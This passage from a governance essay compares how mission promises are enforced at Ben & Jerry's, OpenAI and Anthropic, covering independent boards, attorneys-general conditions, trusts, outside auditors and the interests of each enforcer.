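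The ruling shows that a strong promise can have no independent party to enforce it. The merger agreement entitled Ben & Jerry's to a court order if its owner broke the terms. But that owner, Unilever, also appointed the person who ran Ben & Jerry's. If the independent directors can't sue in the company's name, the right to enforce much of the promise belongs to a company that the owner controls.

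Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors and a plan to replace its charitable foundation. Cohen told Wells-Spackman (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate*, that the company had added the directors improperly to undermine the mission's independence. A spokesperson replied that the appointments gave the brand "the right governance as per the merger agreement". *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission* (Mirza, 2026) describes people with experience in civil rights, environmental justice and free speech, so their backgrounds fit the brand's social mission. We will know more about their independence when they want something that Magnum opposes.

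The existing foundation had warned in July that it might not survive unless Magnum restored its funding. Magnum replied that it was "firmly committed" to providing the money (Harvey, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*). In September Magnum accused Mittal of "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" behaviour (Claims Journal, 2026, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*). Mittal is suing Magnum and Unilever for defamation and says they vilified her for supporting Palestinian rights.

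Fried and Reiter think the independent directors hurt investors and defeated their own purpose, because sales in the territories became permanent. They make the same criticism of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman. Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the Ben & Jerry's disputes, but the argument deserves a serious answer, because people who are accountable to nobody can misjudge their power and lose what they already had.

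The directors' failure may also show the opposite, that they had too little power rather than too much. On paper they could veto uses of the trademark, but Unilever got its way anyway. With a right they could enforce, they might have ended sales in the territories.

Fried and Reiter are more persuasive when they argue that the mission was vague. The company's articles called it progressive but "nonpartisan", and later changes had to be consistent with its historical aims, such as sustainable farming and opposition to growth hormones in milk. People could dispute whether this covered the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. An AI company that lets outsiders act on "safety" should expect similar arguments over whether the term covers a military contract or a political donation.

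### Auditors who stay

All these enforcers depend on information. OpenAI's safety committee can't halt a release over a danger it hasn't heard about, and a trustee who meets the directors a few times a year may learn little about the models.

In September 2026, Altman promised outside evaluators employee-like access, matching Anthropic's pledge. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic will keep its pledge even though it won't slow down alone. Such access would help outsiders enforce the companies' promises. Continuing access is much better than an audit after an accident, when the auditor mostly sees the records the company selects. An evaluator who works there every week can notice that a team has skipped a test, or that managers have changed a threshold just before a launch.

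In the earlier calculation, raising the chance of discovery from 60 to 90 percent raises the chance of enforcement from 36 to 54 percent, which changes the owner's choice without a larger fine. But better discovery helps only if someone can act on the findings. Altman's public promise gives auditors no clear right to sue if OpenAI later narrows their access.

The company can also weaken an audit without ending it. It can choose friendly assessors, keep some models outside the scope, or delay publication. OpenAI's principles for assessors allow time to fix problems before publication, which is reasonable for a security flaw that criminals could exploit. A fixed limit on the delay would stop the company from using the same rule to withhold an embarrassing result indefinitely.

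The attorneys general's conditions may be a better basis for audits. They require OpenAI's company to give the nonprofit, without charge, whatever access to research, models and staff it reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The safety committee could therefore probably hire its own auditors and require the company to give them access. Cutting off that access would breach a contract that two states are monitoring. Not For Private Gain has asked for a similar arrangement, with full-time staff and outside experts for the committee.

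Auditors have interests too. One who wants next year's contract may soften a report, and one who hopes to work at the company may avoid making enemies there. An auditor from a group that campaigns for slower AI may be biased against the company. Owners also legitimately fear that auditors, like their own staff, will leak information. Paying auditors from a separate fund and fixing the length of their contracts would help reduce the pressure to soften reports, and security checks would help prevent leaks.

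### What the enforcers want

| Device | What triggers it | Who enforces it | Way round it | Enforcer's own interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions on OpenAI | A breach, or notice of a major change | Attorneys general of California and Delaware | Persuade them to rewrite the terms | Jobs, tax revenue and re-election |
| Private lawsuit | A breach that harms someone entitled to sue | That person, through a court | Move gradually until the deadline passes | Money or an advantage over a rival |
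| Anthropic's trust | Trustees' view that directors neglect the mission | Trustees, by replacing directors | Amend the trust without them | Their own reputation and choice of successors |
| Ben & Jerry's independent board | A threat to the social mission or brand | Independent directors, within limits | Change the board's membership | Causes the directors care about |
| Auditors with continuing access | Anything they find | Nobody, unless the findings reach someone with legal power | Narrow the scope or end the access | Future contracts and access |

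An owner can fairly object that outsiders will use their power for their own ends. California's memorandum opens with several paragraphs about jobs, tax revenue and economic growth, and its first condition keeps OpenAI's headquarters in the state, none of which has much to do with safe AI. Officials who want a company to stay and grow may hesitate to stop its most profitable product.

But an enforcer needs some reason to do the work. Someone who cares only about the mission may lack money and lawyers, while a competitor has plenty of both. It seems more practical to choose several enforcers with different interests than to look for one with no interests of its own, because an owner who wins over one may still have trouble with another. Musk had a commercial reason to sue, the attorneys general have voters to satisfy, and trustees want to be thought wise.

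A promise is also more likely to be enforced if more than one party can enforce it. In the first example, a 30 percent chance of enforcement was too low to make the owner keep its promise. If two enforcers each have a 30 percent chance and act independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7², or 51 percent, which is enough. OpenAI answers to two attorneys general, but they negotiated together and accepted nearly the same terms, so the second probably adds much less than an independent enforcer would.
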